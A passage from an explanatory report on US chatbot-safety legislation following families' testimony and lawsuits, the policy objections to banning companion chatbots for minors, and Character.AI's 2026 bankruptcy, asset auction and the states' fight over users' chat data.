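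In November, senators hoped to attach a measure on child sexual exploitation to the annual defence bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026), which described the plan, did not mention the GUARD Act. Bills not passed by the end of this Congress in January 2027 will lapse, and the AI LEAD Act will also lose its main sponsor, Durbin, who is retiring.

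### How far the families shaped these texts

The best evidence that Garcia influenced legislation concerns the GUARD Act. Blumenthal, one of its sponsors, said at the April 2026 vote that the bill had "directly resulted" from bipartisan work that included the hearing, and he named Garcia. The timing fits, since the sponsors introduced the bill about six weeks after she testified. But parents were in the room when Blumenthal spoke, and he also said that he and Hawley had been working on AI since 2023.

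The bill's contents match the combined requests of the hearing's witnesses better than they match Garcia's alone. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media asked Congress to limit under-18s' access to AI companions. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association asked for a ban on chatbots posing as psychologists and for persistent reminders that chatbots are not human. The bill also covers Garcia's requests for age assurance and an end to romantic messages, as part of a broader ban. Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* said that families' testimony had "driven" the committee's vote. The unanimous result makes that plausible, but the article's claim is not evidence of how any senator decided.

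The parents' testimony cannot have been the source of the AI LEAD Act, because Durbin described the bill before any of them spoke. The lawsuits may have influenced it, though he did not mention them when he described it. The testimony also came too late to influence California's Assembly, which passed SB 243 on 10 September 2025, six days before the Senate hearing. Garcia had already filed her lawsuit and supported SB 243, and the bill's duties to warn users and respond to suicidal messages correspond to failures she alleged. This is only circumstantial evidence of her influence, since other people were asking for the same protections.

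A.F.'s arbitration dispute, which Durbin called "hideous" at the hearing, may also have contributed to a bill he and Hawley introduced in November 2026 to stop companies from relying on arbitration clauses when a minor has been harmed online. The bill would have helped A.F.'s family, but its more immediate cause was probably the game platform Roblox, the subject of a hearing the next day. At that hearing, Mollenkamp reported, the law professor Myriam Gilles testified that Roblox interprets the existing ban on forced arbitration of sexual assault claims as covering only physical assault.

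### Objections and replies

The GUARD Act is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than SB 243. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, and the GUARD Act's ban on companion chatbots for minors looks similar if the chatbots' messages are speech. SB 243's requirement to disclose that a chatbot is not human restricts speech much less.

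At the 2025 hearing, Blumenthal argued that a chatbot is a product sold for profit, like a car with bad brakes, and not free expression. This argument is weak because novels are also sold for profit, and they are protected speech. The bill's supporters have a stronger case on sexual material, since the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites in 2025, but that reasoning would not justify banning a companion chatbot that never discusses sex.

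A ban on minors also requires checking everyone's age, so adults give up some privacy, as they have at Character.AI. SB 243 largely avoids this by giving extra protection only to users the company knows are minors, but children who lie about their age may not receive it.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans are ineffective ideas borrowed from social media laws. Ambrose, who works for a technology think tank, prefers transparency, better parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. But A.F. had already told the senators that her son got past the controls she had set up. Controls may still help other families, but they are a poor substitute for a safer product.

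Parents also disagree about what their children should be allowed to do. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026) raised this objection to another federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. The foundation had also opposed an early version of SB 243, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

A ban could take away something that isolated teenagers rely on. Ambrose warns against cutting children off from useful tools, and many young people who turn to AI for their mental health say they have nobody they trust to confide in. Prinstein replied that time spent with a chatbot displaces the friendships that teach teenagers to handle conflict. He cited research linking the quality of adolescent relationships to health decades later, but acknowledged that the long-term effects of AI still need study. His argument is strongest for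 teenagers who would otherwise see friends. A ban alone would not give teenagers without friends anyone to talk to, so it would need to come with human help.

Stricter rules also conflict with federal policy. According to NPR, the White House said in June 2026 that it would not stifle AI with "overly burdensome regulation". Hawley's calls for new AI rules put him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Ambrose writes that nearly 100 state bills could leave companies with conflicting duties.

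That risk is real but smaller than one might expect from the number of bills, because many of them copy SB 243. A single federal standard would be simpler for companies, but its value to families would depend on whether it replaced the state laws they now use to sue. That is why Garcia put protecting those laws first on her list.

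## Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale, October to December 2026

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026, nine months after it agreed to settle with the families. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The app stayed online while the company looked for buyers. By 2 December it had chosen to license some of its technology to Disney and to have a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, take over the app. Both deals still needed the approval of the bankruptcy judge, who was due to consider them on 7 and 8 December.

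### How much the lawsuits explain

Adams described the company's finances in a court declaration. Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company partly blamed its legal costs but said the business was unsustainable even without them. The table converts the declaration's figures, which Bot Mutiny lists from Koebler's report, into monthly amounts.

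| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | about $7 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | about $2.5 million |
| Revenue in the best month on record | $5.3 million |
| Loss as of August 2026 | $8 million to $9 million |

Character.AI was already losing money when Garcia filed the first family's lawsuit in October 2024. Computing that year cost more than two and a half times what the company earned in its best month.

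The 2026 figures also put a rough limit on how much the lawsuits could have cost. Even if revenue had matched the record every month, the company would have lost about $4.2 million a month before paying any lawyers:

7.0 + 2.5 − 5.3 = 4.2

That is about half the reported loss. The other half, at most $4.8 million a month, included legal bills and all remaining expenses, such as rent and marketing, so legal costs were probably well below half of the monthly loss. This estimate combines a loss reported for August with averages over eight months, and it could miss a single large payment, such as a settlement.

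According to Bot Mutiny, the company had tried to close the gap by moving to cheaper chips, cutting staff and adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of developing its own from scratch. It also introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month. Many employees left because they doubted the company would survive.

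The lawsuits may have done more damage indirectly. An earlier article by 404 Media, the site Koebler writes for, described users' anger at new advertisements, content filters, age checks and a replacement model that one user called "lobotomized". It attributed the changes to high costs and growing regulation.

The lawsuits probably did more harm by making it difficult for the company to raise money. Koebler argued that other AI companies have similar costs, but that OpenAI and Anthropic keep raising cash while Google and Meta can use their advertising income. Anyone investing in Character.AI after 2024 would have had to worry about future lawsuits and the loss of its founders to Google. The lawsuits probably brought the bankruptcy forward, but the cost of running the service explains more of it.

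### The auction

A company in Chapter 11 can sell its assets with the judge's permission under section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code. The company usually starts with a "stalking horse", a bidder whose offer sets a minimum price for the auction. Character.AI had one for the licence and another for the app.

In 2025, Disney sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's characters. By 18 September 2026, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy filing, the two companies had signed an agreement on services during a transition, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. On 13 October, Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with "certain Company claims".

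These claims are Character.AI's own rights to sue others, not the families' claims against it. The company did not identify them in its auction announcement. Buyers in bankruptcy sometimes acquire the seller's possible claims against themselves so that nobody can bring those claims later, and Disney may have been doing this. Like Google in 2024, Disney would get the technology without taking over the chatbot business.

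Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder for the app on 14 November, one day after that company registered in Delaware. As Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain liabilities. It would receive a $350,000 "break-up fee" if Character.AI sold the app to someone else.

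On 19 November, Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that naming the backer could expose its investment strategy. The judge accepted Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder only on condition that Character.AI name the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

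Character.AI scheduled the auction for 1 December and published the results the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

| Buyer | What it would get | Opening offer | Winning bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smirks and Pangs | The app, website, brand, AI models and some other assets | $10 million in cash, plus certain liabilities | More than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash |
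| Disney | A non-exclusive licence and certain company claims | $20 million | $20 million |

The cash offered for the app more than doubled, so Smirks and Pangs evidently had competition. Immersive Holdings, the backup bidder, can buy the app if the winning bidder does not complete the purchase.

The $24.7 million figure comes from Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026) and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Both headlines were premature because the judge still had to approve the sales at the hearing, originally set for 3 and 4 December. The company expected to complete the sales around 31 December.

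The cash in the $32 million bid matters more to most creditors than the total. The rest is probably mostly debts that the buyer would take on, which helps only the creditors owed those debts. Together, the two buyers would pay about $44.7 million in cash, less than 2% of what Google reportedly paid for its licence in 2024.

Character.AI could spend much of that before creditors receive anything. If it kept losing money at August's rate, it would lose about $22 million in the 80 days between its bankruptcy filing and the planned completion of the sales. It would also have to pay its bankruptcy lawyers and bankers.

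### The dispute over users' chats

On 14 October, two days after the bankruptcy filing, forty state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". According to Bot Mutiny, the notice reserved their right to object later and did not oppose any particular sale. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office noted in *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that the company held private conversations about users' mental health and relationships.

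The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia formally objected to the app's sale on 23 November. A similar coalition objected separately to Disney's licence, according to the Oregon Department of Justice.

The assets for sale included users' profiles and chat histories, their IP addresses and possibly other location data, and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The Illinois Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), summarised the states' objections to the opening terms:

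- The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or respect users' requests to delete their data.
- It could pass the data to a related company or sell it without telling users, the states or the court.
- Character.AI had given bidders information about its safety failures and legal risks that it had not given to the court, the states or users.
- The chatbot service itself appeared to violate state laws against unfair and deceptive practices.
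- The only employee the buyer had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer, although Character.AI had told the court that the bidder had no ties to it.

The job for the lawyer does not prove an earlier connection, but it was a good reason to ask who was behind the bid. According to Hong, the states also argued that nobody could transfer the app without the safeguards that state consumer-protection and companion-chatbot laws require.

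The states asked the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder, deny its break-up fee, and exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. The judge accepted the bidder that same week. Because Smirks and Pangs won the auction, it will not collect the fee if the sale goes through.

The states' best evidence was Character.AI's privacy policy, which stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Under US bankruptcy law, a bankrupt company whose policy forbids transferring personal information can sell that information only after the court arranges for an independent privacy ombudsman, holds a hearing, and finds that nobody has shown the sale would break other laws. A separate federal law bars companies from sharing the personal information of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission.

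Character.AI replied in its auction announcement that it was not selling data "to a data buyer". It said user information would move with the app so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chats. The distinction is reasonable, since many users would be upset to lose years of conversations. But it protects them only if the contract or the judge's order limits what the new owner can do with the data. In the announcement, the company described the buyer as committed to high privacy standards but mentioned no binding limits.

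The company also said that it would not transfer the accounts of under-18 users, "or their associated data", to Smirks and Pangs. If the final contract includes that exclusion, the states will have won much of what they wanted for children. The News International reported that the deal covers 21 million user accounts, but that total probably includes the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors.

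The exclusion may still not cover many children's chats. Children who gave a false adult age may have adult accounts. Someone who used the app at 16 in 2023 is now an adult, and the company's wording does not clearly cover that person's old conversations. The states had asked the court for broader protection, covering chats "created when they were minors". The sale also includes the company's AI models, and Kentucky alleges that the company trained its model on children's data.

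Character.AI did not say in its announcement what would happen to the children's data it kept. Deleting the data would protect the children's privacy but could destroy evidence that Kentucky or an injured child needs. The judge could instead order the company to store the records securely and let only people involved in lawsuits see them.

### What happens to families' claims

The bankruptcy automatically pauses lawsuits against Character Technologies and most attempts to collect money from it. A family with an unfinished case can ask the bankruptcy judge for permission to continue, or file a claim for payment and wait. If the family has not settled with Google and the founders, it can usually keep suing them.

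A bankruptcy judge cannot hold the trial that decides a claim for injury or death. The claim must go to another court, where the family keeps any right to a jury. This special protection preserves the family's chance to prove its case but does not give the company more money to pay them.

Character.AI asked to sell its assets free and clear of claims "to the fullest extent authorized by section 363". In such a sale, the buyer takes the assets without most of the seller's earlier debts. People with claims against the seller have to seek payment from the sale money, which the old company keeps for its creditors. The judge would have to approve these terms. Smirks and Pangs might agree to take on particular liabilities, but a buyer has little reason to take on injury claims.

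A settlement may not bind the buyer in such a sale either. In *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003), flight attendants had settled a sex-discrimination suit against TWA in return for travel vouchers before American Airlines bought the airline's assets in bankruptcy. The federal appeals court whose rulings bind Delaware's bankruptcy judges held that American did not have to honour the vouchers. If Character.AI still owed a family settlement money, the family probably could not collect it from the app's new owner.

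That family would also be among the last to be paid. Lenders with a right to particular assets are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy, some wages and some taxes. Most suppliers and injured people share what is left in proportion to what the company owes them. A family with a signed settlement at least has a fixed amount owed to it, while one without must first prove its claim.

The sale would not protect Smirks and Pangs from lawsuits over harm it causes after taking over the app. People harmed earlier might also be able to sue the new owner if they were not properly notified of the sale. In 2016, a federal appeals court in New York let some car owners pursue claims against the new General Motors over faulty ignition switches because the old company had not properly notified them before its 2009 bankruptcy sale. That ruling does not bind a Delaware court, but it could help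 parents who, like Sewell's, learn only later that their child had used Character.AI.

It is unclear how much of this affects the five settled cases. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address how the bankruptcy would treat the lawsuits, and the company had not yet filed its full list of assets and debts. Its list of creditors and others to notify had more than 200 parties on it.

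The most important unknown is whether Character.AI still owed the families money when it filed. As of late July, a judge had apparently not yet approved at least one child's settlement in Colorado. If Google or an insurer was responsible for paying, the bankruptcy would matter much less, but it is unclear whether Character.AI had insurance covering these claims or who had agreed to pay.

Any family that Character.AI had paid in the 90 days before its bankruptcy, a period that began on 14 July, might have to return the money. The law sometimes allows a bankrupt company to recover such payments so that some creditors do not get more than their share. A payment from Google's or an insurer's own funds would usually be safe.

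Google's position as a creditor is also unclear. It gave up its loan to Character.AI in the 2024 deal, but it could have a claim for unpaid cloud-computing bills or, if it paid more than its share of the settlement, for reimbursement. If the court allowed such a claim, it could leave less for other creditors, including injured users. The News International reported in December that Character.AI still faced private lawsuits over suicide and self-harm, but did not make clear how many were unsettled.
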